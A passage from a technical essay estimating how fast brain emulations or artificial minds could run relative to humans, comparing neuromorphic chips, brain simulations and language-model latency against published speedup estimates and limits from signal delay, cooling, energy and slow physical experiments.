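Setting up a run also takes time. Loading a network takes about a minute the first time. After that, changing the connection strengths and running ten subjective seconds takes about ten seconds of clock time, of which the wafer needs only a millisecond for the run. The effective S is therefore about 1 for short experiments and approaches 10,000 only in long, uninterrupted runs.

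Connecting several chips adds a delay to the network. BrainScaleS-2 has 512 neurons per chip and normally runs at S = 1,000. Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025), in *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, tested a four-chip prototype and found that a spike takes 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds to travel between chips. At S = 1,000 this is about one subjective millisecond, which is reasonable for a connection in the brain. At S = 10,000 it would be about ten subjective milliseconds, equal to the reference brain's long-range delay. Users can lower the speed if the delay disturbs their network.

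Distance causes very little of this delay. At half the speed of light, the spike takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel along two links of at most 37.5 centimetres each. Nearly all the rest comes from encoding the spike, looking up its destination and passing it between circuits that run on different clocks. In a full system of 24 neuron chips, the 24 control chips that handle communication together use about 400 watts, more than ten times as much as the neuron chips.

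### Digital simulation of brain tissue

A digital simulation calculates each neuron's state in small time steps. It is usually slower than an analog circuit, but it can run any model that fits in memory. The standard test is the cortical microcircuit, the model that Schmidt and colleagues had to shrink. It represents the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface, with about 77,000 simple neurons and 300 million synapses, and advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

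*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collects the results of researchers who competed to run this model faster. The field measures speed by the real-time factor, which is 1/S. The table converts the main results to S and adds the current record, set in 2026.

| Year | Hardware | S | Clock time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | One graphics processor (GPU) | 0.54 | 184 microseconds |
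| 2019 | SpiNNaker, a machine built for neural simulation | 1 | 100 microseconds |
| 2022 | IBM machine with hundreds of reconfigurable chips (FPGAs) | 4 | 25 microseconds |
| 2023 | One newer GPU | 3.7 | 27 microseconds |
| 2023 | 35 FPGAs | 20 | 5 microseconds |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore processors | 22.7 | 4.4 microseconds |

Even the record of 4.4 microseconds per step is thousands of times longer than a processor's clock cycle. Calculating a simple neuron's new state takes only a few operations. Most of the step is spent finding out which neurons fired, sending that information to the right processors, and looking up the affected synapses, which are scattered through memory.

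Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) set the current record in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* by reducing the time spent accessing memory. Each of the many cores in a Graphcore processor has its own fast memory on the chip. They sorted the cores into groups so that each core stores only the synapses between one group of sending neurons and one group of receiving neurons. When a neuron fires, each receiving group gets one message and looks up the synapses locally.

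The model needed at least four processors to fit. Using eight reduced S from 22.7 to at most 15.6, because the extra communication took more time than the extra cores saved. Uneven work also causes delay. A typical thread handles fewer than three active synapses per step, but the busiest handles roughly 5 to 14 times the average, depending on the grouping, and all the cores must wait for it before exchanging the next spikes.

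Researchers hope to reach S = 100, which would leave one microsecond per step. Senk and colleagues explain that delays in ordinary hardware make this difficult. Sending a message between computers takes at least 0.5 microseconds on a modern high-speed network and 5 on an older one. If the computers have to exchange spikes after every step, the older network limits S to 20 and the modern one to 200, even if calculation takes no time. A single GPU has delays too. A widely used program starts four separate tasks on the GPU in every step, and starting each one takes at least 2.5 microseconds, so S can't exceed 10. Senk and colleagues consider S = 100 plausible for purpose-built machines with smaller transistors, provided that communication is fast enough.

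Energy use has fallen along with simulation time. The Graphcore processors used 11.4 kilojoules to simulate 15 minutes of activity, drawing about 290 watts while running. They used 13 nanojoules each time a spike reached a synapse, about the same as BrainScaleS-1. Senk and colleagues cite estimates of 19 to 760 femtojoules for the brain, roughly 17,000 to 700,000 times less.

The reference brain has about 3.3 million times as many synapses as the microcircuit. That many copies of the Graphcore system, each running at S = 22.7, would together use about 950 megawatts, the output of a large power station. They would not simulate a whole brain, because the simulated microcircuits would not be connected to each other.

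### What happens as networks grow

Connecting the patches slows a simulation. In a small model, many of a neuron's targets share a processor, so one message can reach them all. In a large model, its few thousand targets may be spread over thousands of processors. Each spike then needs thousands of messages, each requiring a separate memory look-up for only one or two synapses. Senk and colleagues report that a model of 32 connected areas of the macaque visual system, each based on the microcircuit, still runs far slower than real time on ordinary processors and GPUs.

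The largest simulations run tens to hundreds of times slower than real time. In late 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions simulated an entire mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with about 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds, so S was about 0.03. A 2024 simulation had 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and ran on about 14,000 GPUs. Its neurons were much simpler, but it still ran at only about 1/120 of real time, or S = 0.008.

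These figures don't isolate the effect of size, because the mouse neurons took far more calculation than those in the microcircuit. An emulation would have one advantage over the microcircuit. Its long-range signals can arrive many steps later, so distant processors could exchange spikes less often.

Fruit flies allow a more direct test, because researchers have mapped the connections of their entire nervous system. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) simulated a fly's brain of about 140,000 neurons on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, which are designed for networks that communicate by spikes. They combined parallel synapses between the same two neurons, leaving about 15 million connections.

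In the first experiment, they stimulated about 20 neurons that respond to sugar. Only about 0.3% of the brain became active, and one second of activity took 54 milliseconds to simulate (S = 19). They then made every neuron fire at random at a fixed rate, with connections too weak to affect the firing. The speed fell sharply because the machine still had to deliver every spike.

| Average firing rate | Clock time per subjective second | S |
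|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per second (sugar experiment) | 0.054 seconds | 19 |
| 0.5 per second | 0.19 seconds | 5.3 |
| 5 per second | 0.95 seconds | 1.1 |
| 10 per second | 1.7 seconds | 0.57 |
| 40 per second | 5.8 seconds | 0.17 |

The network had the same size and wiring throughout, so the spikes caused the slowdown. Making the time steps ten times longer raised S to 81 in the sugar experiment, but only from 0.17 to 0.21 at 40 spikes per second. An emulation on such hardware would therefore slow down whenever its neurons became more active, unless it always ran slowly enough to handle the periods of highest activity.

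Ye (2026), in *FPGAFly*, ran a slightly larger fly model, which includes the nerve cord, on a single FPGA. The model has 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections, and on average it simulates 100 milliseconds of activity in 87 milliseconds, so S is about 1.15. Memory was the main difficulty. Every neuron's state has to be read and written back every 0.1 milliseconds, which at real-time speed would require 17 gigabytes per second, nearly seven times what the external memory could deliver. Ye compressed each neuron's state from 41 bits to 24 so that all the states fit on the chip. Only about 42% of individual spikes then matched those of the uncompressed model, although overall firing rates hardly changed. When the input images were very bright, the simulated neurons fired more and the simulation fell slightly behind real time.

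### Why language models write one token at a time

A large language model is an artificial neural network that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each pass through the network calculates how likely every possible next token is, and the program running the network picks one. That token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the next pass can't begin until the program has chosen it. The model can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel because they are all available from the start. Each pass is also sequential, since the network has dozens of layers and each layer needs the result of the one before.

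Two things set a minimum time for a pass. The processors have to read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory, and if the model is spread over several processors, they have to combine their partial results within each layer. If the weights take up M bytes and k processors can each read β bytes per second, the time per token is at least

T = M/(kβ) + nLτ

where L is the number of layers, n is the number of exchanges per layer and τ is the time per exchange. This leaves out the arithmetic, which takes less time than reading the weights when the model is writing only one text. It also leaves out reading the stored results for earlier tokens, which takes longer as the text grows.

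A model with 70 billion two-byte weights and 80 layers, running on eight Nvidia H100 processors, would take about 6 milliseconds per token, or generate about 170 tokens per second. Each H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so together they need 5.2 milliseconds to read the 140 gigabytes of weights. With two exchanges per layer, each taking 5 microseconds, communication adds 0.8 milliseconds.

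| Processors | Reading weights | Exchanges | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.2 ms | 0.8 ms | 170 |
| 64 | 0.65 ms | 0.8 ms | 690 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.8 ms | 1,250 |

The table optimistically assumes that exchanges take no longer when more processors take part. Even so, using eight times as many processors makes the model only about four times faster, and it could not exceed 1,250 tokens per second with any number of processors. If an exchange took 0.5 microseconds, the shortest network delay that Senk and colleagues mention, the maximum would be 12,500 tokens per second.

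Chip designers can shorten both terms by keeping the weights in memory on the chip. In May 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured about 2,500 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick on wafer-sized chips from Cerebras, which do this. The same model reached about 1,000 tokens per second on Nvidia's Blackwell processors. Maverick has 400 billion weights but uses only 17 billion of them for each token, which greatly reduces M.

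Software can also produce more than one token per pass. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This works because the large model can process the tokens it is given in parallel, even if they are only guesses. The system discards everything from the first wrong token onwards, so the gain depends on how predictable the text is.

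### Tokens per second and the speed-up factor

A language model has no S, because it doesn't reproduce the dynamics of any particular brain. The ratio of its output rate to a person's depends on the human activity used for comparison. At about four tokens for every three words, someone who speaks 150 words per minute produces 3.3 tokens per second, so a model that writes 2,500 tokens per second is about 750 times faster. The same model is about 2,800 times faster than someone typing 40 words per minute.

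Neither figure measures how fast the model thinks. People do much of their thinking without putting it into words, while a model may write thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning before giving a one-line answer. Comparing how long a person and a model take to finish the same task is more informative, but the ratio of their times varies from task to task and also reflects how well each does the task.

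Companies that run language models often quote much higher rates for a whole machine, but these measure throughput, the total output across many users. A processor can read a weight from memory once and use it for many texts. An H100 can do about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one two-byte weight, and each text needs only two of them (a multiplication and an addition). Up to about 300 texts can therefore share a pass before the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. Sharing raises the machine's total output almost 300-fold, but each text takes as long as it would alone.

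### Picosecond neurons

Superconducting circuits can produce spikes much faster than any of these machines. A Josephson junction, which is two superconductors separated by a thin barrier, emits a voltage pulse when it switches. The pulse's height multiplied by its duration is always about 2 millivolt-picoseconds (Planck's constant divided by twice the electron's charge), so a pulse one millivolt high lasts about 2 picoseconds. A spike in a biological neuron lasts about a millisecond, or 500 million times as long.

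Researchers have connected very few such neurons. In 2017, Kenneth Segall and colleagues tested a circuit of two that excited each other. Larger networks would lose much of the speed, because one pulse is too weak to drive thousands of synapses. Circuits that split a pulse in two and restore its strength would need 14 stages to reach 10,000 synapses. At 5 picoseconds per stage, this takes 70 picoseconds, 35 times as long as the pulse. Light travels 0.6 millimetres in 2 picoseconds, so signal delay would also slow down any network larger than that. The optoelectronic neurons described earlier avoid the splitting problem by sending light, but their designers aim for 20 MHz, or one pulse every 50 nanoseconds, which is thousands of times longer than a picosecond pulse.

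### Comparison of the systems

The powers below cover different parts of each system, so they are only roughly comparable. A dash means that no comparable figure is available.

| System | Size | S | Power | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS-1 | 7,712 neurons, 2.4 million synapses | 10,000 | At most 2 kW | Time constants of the circuits; links off the wafer |
| BrainScaleS-2, several chips | 512 neurons per chip, four chips tested | 1,000 | About 400 W for 24 control chips | Delay of about 1 microsecond between chips |
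| Cortical microcircuit on four Graphcore processors | 77,000 neurons, 300 million synapses | 22.7 | 290 W, processors only | Synapse look-ups and exchange of spikes |
| Fly brain on 12 Loihi 2 chips | 140,000 neurons, 15 million connections | 0.17 to 19 | – | Number of spikes to deliver |
| Fly nervous system on one FPGA | 166,700 neurons, 25.6 million connections | 1.15 | – | Memory size and bandwidth |
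| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses | 0.03 | – | Detailed neuron models and communication |
| Human-scale network on 14,000 GPUs | 86 billion neurons | 0.008 | – | Memory access and communication |
| Language model on eight H100s (calculated) | 70 billion weights | Undefined; 170 tokens per second | Up to 5.6 kW | Reading weights, then exchanges in each layer |

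## Published estimates of accelerated minds, tested against the limits

No existing machine runs a mind, so published estimates of S depend on arguments about what hardware could do. Most of these arguments start from how much faster electronic components are than neurons.

### Where the figures come from

Bostrom's most quoted speedups are 10,000 and 1,000,000. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces the passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. At S = 10,000, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At S = 1,000,000, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. This is correct, since a millionth of a thousand years is just under nine hours. Bostrom also imagines an emulation at S = 10,000 watching a dropped teacup fall for several hours, but a one-metre fall takes less than half a second,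 which would be only about 75 subjective minutes.

The passage illustrates these speeds but doesn't derive them. In *Superintelligence*, an essay with the same title as the later book, Bostrom (2009) says that an artificial neuron can work a million times faster than a biological one. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of the book, hardware components could be ten million times faster than neurons, and signals between them could travel about two million times faster than nerve signals. The ratio for signals is close to 2.5 million, which is the speed of light divided by the signal speed of the fastest nerve fibres.

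Hanson starts from a neuron's reaction time, which *Scales* puts at 20 milliseconds or more. The fastest circuits known at the time could switch in 1.5 picoseconds, about ten billion times faster. If a parallel program could compute in 10,000 of these cycles whether a neuron fires, an emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain. Hanson thinks this is feasible if energy and cooling are cheap enough to justify such fast circuits, because quite complex parallel programs fit into 10,000 cycles.

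Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares get a lower figure from slower components. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book on the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares transistors that switch billions of times per second with neurons that fire at most about a hundred times per second. Even if one spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a forum post, assumes that a whole thought, rather than a single spike, takes about a thousand clock cycles, and so estimates a millionfold speedup.

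These arguments all depend on four premises: electronic components are much faster than neurons, a mind speeds up in proportion to its components, a machine can update a neuron in a small number of sequential steps, and someone can supply the energy and remove the heat.

### Faster components

Few people dispute that electronic components are faster than neurons. Jacob Cannell argues in *brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know* that the brain is slow because it saves energy by running on about 70 millivolts, compared with about a volt for a processor. The top speed of a transistor circuit also falls steeply as its voltage approaches the level at which its transistors turn on.

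However, Cannell's own estimate is that transistors running on the brain's voltages could still switch at megahertz rates, a thousand times faster than neurons. They might not make a usable computer, because at room temperature 70 millivolts lets a transistor carry only about 15 times as much current when it's on as when it's off, so the circuit would leak heavily. But a machine that can draw more power than a brain doesn't have to use such low voltages.

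Cannell also points out that the fastest nerve signals travel about ten centimetres in a millisecond, roughly the duration of a spike, and that signals in a computer travel about the same distance in a nanosecond clock cycle. The computer's signals are therefore about a million times faster, and its clock cycle is about a million times shorter than a spike.

### Faster minds

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, argues that fast components don't necessarily make a fast mind. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains that no useful calculation finishes in one cycle of a processor's clock. On Nvidia's A100, an AI processor from 2020, reading from the fastest cache takes about 30 cycles, and reading from the next fastest takes 200 to 350. Multiplying two matrices, the basic operation of a neural network, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles, and a multiplication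 that uses the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A language model with 100 layers needs at least 200 such efficient multiplications in sequence for each token, which takes about 20 milliseconds and limits the model to about 50 tokens per second.

Erdil is right about clock rates, but 50 tokens per second was a limit on using the chips economically. At 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, the same 200 steps would take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens per second if enough chips shared the work and communicated instantly. Cerebras's wafer-sized chips had reached 2,500 tokens per second by 2025.

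Erdil prefers to compare throughput. By common estimates, an H100 performs about as many operations per second as the brain, so he thinks today's models don't think faster than people in any meaningful sense. But throughput, unlike latency, doesn't determine how soon a sequence of dependent thoughts finishes.

An engineer who works on AI chips replied to Erdil with a design for a much faster machine, in which every connection in the network has its own multiplier so that no weight has to come from a distant memory. The engineer calculated that a model with 175 billion connections would need 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. The correct figure is about 620,000, because the calculation uses the peak rate an H100 reaches only by skipping connections with a weight of zero, which is twice its ordinary peak rate. If a person's reaction time of 300 milliseconds corresponds to 187 layers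 at ten cycles each, a millionfold speed-up requires a clock of 6.25 GHz.

Erdil answered that a brain-scale version would need 10^15 multipliers by the engineer's original count and would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes more than three microseconds to travel a kilometre, which would limit the clock to about 300 kHz. That is only 300 times the 1 kHz the engineer had assumed for the brain.

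That limit is too strict, because a signal in the brain doesn't have to cross the whole brain in a millisecond. If it can take 10 milliseconds, as in the reference brain, light could cross a square of that area from corner to corner fast enough for S = 1,500. Stacking the silicon would raise the limit further. Two billion chips, each a millimetre thick, would fit into a cube about 13 metres wide, which light could cross fast enough for S of about 140,000.

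Heat would be a bigger problem. With one update per clock cycle, S = 140,000 would need a clock of 140 MHz. If the chips' power fell in proportion to the clock rate, two billion H100s would still give off about 110 gigawatts, or nearly 12,000 watts per square centimetre of the cube's surface. That is slightly more than Drexler's unbuilt cooling design could remove.

### Steps per neuron

The published estimates differ mainly in the assumed number of steps per neuron and the assumed time per step. The formula given at the beginning, S = 1/(Dτ), makes them comparable, where D is the number of sequential steps per subjective second and τ is the time per step.

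| Assumption | Steps per subjective second | Time per step | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clock cycles per thought | 1,000 | 1 nanosecond | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 operations per spike, 100 spikes per second | 100,000 | 1 nanosecond | 10,000 |
| 10,000 cycles per 20-millisecond reaction | 500,000 | 1.5 picoseconds | 1.3 million |
| 10,000 transitions per millisecond (the reference brain) | 10,000,000 | 1 picosecond | 100,000 |

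The first row allows a thousand cycles for a thought, which is too few for an emulation. Those cycles take a microsecond at 1 GHz, so a millionfold speed-up implies that the same thought takes a brain about a second. To cover that second, an emulation that advances one millisecond at a time has to add up each neuron's inputs a thousand times. Each sum takes 14 rounds, so the additions alone take 14,000 steps.

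Yudkowsky and Soares use their thousand operations to estimate how quickly a machine could do the abstract work of human-style thinking. They don't claim that it could simulate a neuron's chemistry in that many steps, so their figure suits an artificial mind better than an emulation. The figure covers only the effect of a spike as it travels to other neurons, not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. They know of no scientific consensus on how much computing that takes, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand steps in sequence. If it added a thousand steps, S would fall to 5,000.

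Their assumption of a nanosecond per operation is cautious, however. A nanosecond is a typical clock cycle, long enough for a signal to pass through many transistors in a row. If each of their thousand operations is a single transistor switching in a picosecond, the whole sequence takes a nanosecond and S rises to ten million. Their figure is about right if each operation is a complete arithmetic operation.

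Hanson's estimate of a million depends heavily on the 20-millisecond reaction time. A neuron may take that long to react to a new input, but other inputs keep arriving. An emulation that tracks spikes therefore has to update the neuron every millisecond. If each update took 10,000 cycles, S would fall to about 67,000. The 1.5-picosecond cycle is far shorter than the clock cycle of any processor. At 5 GHz, 10,000 cycles take two microseconds, so S would be 10,000 even with the full 20 milliseconds for each reaction.

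Better hardware could avoid part of this objection. The calculation for one neuron is always the same, so a purpose-built circuit could do much of it in parallel. Analog circuits like those in BrainScaleS don't need separate steps.

### Energy and memory

Cannell gives the most detailed argument that a fast mind would use too much power. He considers a computer built like the brain, with about 10^14 synapses that each store a value and do arithmetic with it. It uses about 10 watts at 1 kHz. At 1 MHz (S = 1,000), a brain-sized version would use 10 kilowatts and give off 100 watts per square centimetre, about as much as a graphics chip. At 1 GHz (S = 1,000,000), it would use 10 megawatts and give off 100,000 watts per square centimetre, far more than the surface of the Sun.

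If energy per operation doesn't depend on speed, a subjective year takes 88 kilowatt-hours at any S, which costs about nine dollars at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The difficulty is removing the heat, because at S = 1,000,000 the machine turns all of this energy into heat within 32 seconds. Removing it is much easier if the machine is larger than a brain.

Cannell also argues that, at a fixed power, a machine with a faster clock must have a smaller memory. Power limits how many bytes the machine can move per second, so it can read a large memory slowly or a small one quickly. In his 10-watt example, the machine can run 10^14 bytes at less than 1 kHz or 10^8 bytes at gigahertz speeds, but 10^8 bytes is far too little for a mind.

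Cannell applies the same reasoning to graphics processors. One chip can do about as much arithmetic as a brain but has less than a thousandth of the memory. A brain-sized network would need about 1,000 chips, which together could run 1,000 copies at normal speed. In a comment, he adds that a million chips would run a million copies, not one copy a thousand times faster.

The comment goes too far. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and needs 24 milliseconds to read all of it. If an emulation filled the memory of 1,000 such chips and had to read each synapse only once per subjective second, memory would limit it to S of about 42. Spreading the same emulation over 10,000 chips, each a tenth full, would raise that limit to 420. More chips would therefore speed up a single mind until communication between them became the limit. If the chips exchanged spikes once per subjective millisecond and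 each exchange took half a microsecond, that limit would be S = 2,000.

The problem is also mostly limited to processors that fetch each weight from a separate memory. A machine with a circuit at every synapse can read its whole memory at once, and Cannell's figures of 10 kilowatts and 10 megawatts are for this kind of machine. His argument rules out a much faster mind on 10 watts, but not on 10 megawatts.

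### Signal delay and cooling together

None of these estimates accounts for signal delay and cooling together. The calculation in this part does, and its results don't come from any of the works above.

Cannell keeps the machine the size of a brain, which wastes most of the time available for signals. At S = 1,000, the reference brain's 10-millisecond delay becomes 10 microseconds, and a signal at half the speed of light needs less than a nanosecond to travel ten centimetres. The machine could be much larger, with far more surface for cooling. Suppose it is a ball of radius R, with signals that travel at speed v. If τ now stands for the brain's long-range delay, a signal has a time τ/S to cross the ball, so the largest possible radius is

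R = vτ/2S

Let P be the power the machine would use at S = 1 and φ the heat flux its cooling can remove. If the energy per subjective second doesn't depend on S, the machine produces PS watts of heat, and this can't exceed 4πR²φ. Substituting the largest radius gives

S³ = πφv²τ²/P

A larger ball would deliver its signals too late, and a smaller one would have too little surface. The table assumes a signal speed of half the speed of light, τ = 10 milliseconds and φ = 10^6 watts per square metre (100 watts per square centimetre, as for a typical chip).

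| Power at S = 1 | Hardware it represents | Maximum S | Diameter | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 MW | Enough copies of the Graphcore system to match the brain's synapses | 5,500 | 270 m | 230 GW |
| 1 MW | A spike-level emulation (10^18 operations) at 1 picojoule per operation | 19,000 | 78 m | 19 GW |
| 700 W | The reference brain on H100s at their peak 16-bit rate | 220,000 | 7 m | 150 MW |
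| 20 W | Hardware as efficient as the brain | 710,000 | 2.1 m | 14 MW |
| 0.29 mW | The reference brain at the Landauer bound | 29 million | 5 cm | 8.4 kW |

The speedup S grows only as the cube root of efficiency, so hardware that uses a thousandth of the energy runs a mind ten times faster. The Landauer bound is more than three billion times lower than a megawatt, but reaching it would raise S only about 1,500-fold.

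With Cannell's 10 watts and the same cooling, the formula gives an S of about 890,000, compared with 1,000 for his brain-sized machine. The difference is entirely due to the machine's larger size, 1.7 metres across.

The ball must also hold enough hardware. In the 20-watt case it has a volume of about 5,000 litres and performs 7 × 10^20 operations per second, so each litre has to match about 140 H100s. Bare chips of that size are thin enough for hundreds to fit in a litre, but coolant pipes would take up some of that space.

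### Testing the estimates

The formula also gives the most power a mind could use at S = 1 and still be able to reach a given speed. The last column assumes Drexler's cooling design, which would remove 100 times as much heat as ordinary chip cooling.

| S | Largest diameter | Power allowed at S = 1, 100 W per square centimetre | Power allowed at S = 1, 10,000 W per square centimetre |
|---|---|---|---|
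| 10,000 | 150 m | 7 MW | 700 MW |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 m | 7 W | 700 W |
| 2,000,000 | 75 cm | 0.9 W | 90 W |
| 10,000,000 | 15 cm | 7 mW | 0.7 W |

S = 10,000 is easily within these limits. The machine could use 10,000 times as much energy per subjective second as the reference brain would need on H100s at their peak rate. If Yudkowsky and Soares's figure is too high, the likely reason is the number of sequential steps.

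A millionfold speed-up is much harder. With ordinary cooling, the hardware would have to do the brain's work with about a third of the energy. With Drexler's cooling, the H100's peak efficiency would be just enough, but real systems rarely reach their peak and also use energy to move data.

At a speedup of ten million, hardware would have to be about 30 times more efficient than the brain, even with Drexler's cooling. The dispute between Cannell and *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* is partly about whether hardware can be that efficient. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that physics permits minds millions or even billions of times faster than human ones. At a speedup of a billion, the ball would be 1.5 millimetres across. With ordinary cooling, it could use only 7 nanowatts at S = 1, about 40,000 times less than the Landauer minimum for the reference brain's erasures,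 so the machine would have to be reversible.

### Changing the assumptions

S also grows only as the cube root of φ, so better cooling raises it slowly. Peking University's cooler, which removes 3,000 watts per square centimetre, would raise S for the 20-watt machine from 710,000 to 2.2 million if it cooled a whole machine as well as it cools a single chip.

Fast-flowing water could remove even more heat. A commenter on Cannell's post calculates that water moving at 100 metres per second through pipes with a total cross-section of 100 square centimetres would carry away 400 megawatts if it warmed from 0 to 100°C. The arithmetic is right, but just accelerating the water to that speed would take five megawatts, and friction in narrow branching pipes would take more.

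The maximum speedup S grows as τ^(2/3), where τ is the allowed signal delay, so an emulation in which every signal has to arrive within one millisecond instead of ten would run at most about 150,000 times faster on 20-watt hardware.

Long wires reduce it too. The calculation assumes that a larger machine uses no more energy per operation, which is reasonable for optical links but not for ordinary wires, where the energy grows with distance. Suppose all of the 20 watts went into wires and grew in proportion to the machine's radius, starting from the size of a brain. The limit would then be

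S² = 2πφvτR₀/P

where R₀ is the brain's radius of about 7 centimetres. S would fall from 710,000 to about 180,000.

Reversible hardware changes the exponent. Its power grows as S² instead of S, so if it uses a power P_r at S = 1,

S⁴ = πφv²τ²/P_r

The improved devices considered earlier, at 10 microwatts, would reach a speed of about 920,000, only 3% more than the 890,000 that irreversible hardware reaches at 10 watts. The gain is small because both speeds are close to the crossover speed of a million. Frank's 180-nanometre technology, at about 1 watt, would reach only 52,000. Devices at the optimistic end of his range, which lose 10^12 times less energy than the 180-nanometre technology, could reach 52 million in a ball 3 centimetres across.

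The sequential steps set a separate limit, which cooling can't change. If the reference brain needs 10^7 sequential transitions per subjective second, as assumed, and each takes a picosecond, S can't exceed 100,000. The three most efficient machines in the table of maximum speeds would have to run below their thermal limits until engineers made switches faster or reduced the number of steps.

### Sensing and acting

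A mind can gain a lot of thinking time without being able to observe or do much more. Sandberg points out that the world looks dim and noisy through a fast sensor. If light delivers energy at a rate I and the sensor takes f samples per second, each sample receives energy I/f.

If a camera pixel receives 10,000 photons in a hundredth of a second, the count varies randomly by about 1%, too little to notice. At S = 1,000, a subjective hundredth of a second brings only ten photons, and the variation is over 30%. At S = 1,000,000, the pixel receives about one photon per subjective second. The mind could use light a million times brighter or wait almost three subjective hours for a normal exposure. Waiting would usually be good enough, because most of the scene wouldn't change in the meantime.

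Acting is slow for a similar reason. If a processor runs at frequency f and controls a device of size L through signals of speed v, a command and its reply take

2Lf/v

cycles. (Sandberg prints 2L/vf, but a number of cycles is a time multiplied by a frequency.) For a robot arm one metre long and a 1 GHz processor, this comes to about 13 cycles at half the speed of light.

The arm itself takes much longer to respond. Sandberg allows for this with a constant K, the response time per metre of length, which gives (2/v + K)Lf cycles in total. A push travels through steel at about 5 kilometres per second, the speed of sound in the metal, so the far end of a one-metre arm can't start moving for 0.2 milliseconds. That is 200,000 cycles at 1 GHz. At S = 1,000,000 it is more than three subjective minutes, and picking something up would take subjective days.

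Since K multiplies L, smaller devices respond sooner. Hanson expects emulations at a thousand times human speed to use bodies about a millimetre tall, for which gravity would seem weaker and wind stronger. At a million times human speed, the same scaling gives a body about two micrometres tall, the size of a bacterium. The computer running the mind would be far too large to fit inside, so it would have to control the body from nearby. *Superintelligence 5* mentions the other option of living in a virtual world.

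### Waiting for experiments and people

According to *Superintelligence 6*, the writer Kevin Kelly doubts that faster thinking would speed up progress very much, because slower processes would soon hold it back. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* lists some of these processes. Scientists have to run experiments and engineers have to build and test prototypes, and both can go only as fast as the physical, biological or social system involved allows. Factories and power supplies take years to build, and lawyers have to obtain permits. The post argues that simulation can't replace most experiments because most real systems are too complicated to simulate.

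Amdahl's law applies to projects as well as to computers. If a person would spend a tenth of a project waiting for the outside world and the rest thinking, a mind at S = 100 would finish it 9.2 times as fast. At S = 1,000 the factor is 9.9, and it never exceeds 10. Working with ordinary people also limits the speedup because, as Sandberg notes, the slowest participant sets the pace of an interaction. For this reason, he expects fast systems to deal mostly with each other.

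The waiting time isn't fixed, however. A mind with years to think between two experiments could choose the next one more carefully, learn more from old data and prepare many experiments to run at the same time. It could also prefer small systems that react quickly. A commenter on *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* suggests that microscopic self-copying machines could avoid the slow construction of factories by doubling in number about every 100 seconds. Nobody has built such machines, and at S = 1,000,000 each doubling would take more than three subjective years.

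Some work hardly depends on the outside world. A mathematician can check a proof without an experiment, and a programmer can test most software on the computer that runs it. Sandberg adds that internal faults in fast programs show up quickly, but faults that appear only in contact with people or the environment take as long to find as before.

Long periods of isolated thought may also produce less than their length suggests. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* argues that researchers who don't explain and defend their work to others follow blind alleys, miss small but fatal mistakes and reinvent what other fields already know. A group of fast minds could correct each other, but according to the essay, groups can share the same errors or lack the right expertise. The thousand years of work in Bostrom's working day would therefore probably achieve less than a thousand years of ordinary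 scholarship, in which thousands of people criticise each other's results and test them against the world.

Speed matters most where a small lead decides the outcome. Sandberg cites estimates that a one-millisecond advantage in financial trading is worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. In other cases, more speed adds little once a system is fast enough. An airbag controller has 15 to 30 milliseconds after a crash to decide whether to inflate the bag, and purpose-built electronics could already do this in the early 1970s. A mind at S = 1,000 would have 15 to 30 subjective seconds to decide, and one at S = 1,000,000 would have four to eight hours, but the extra subjective time would not make the airbag inflate any sooner.
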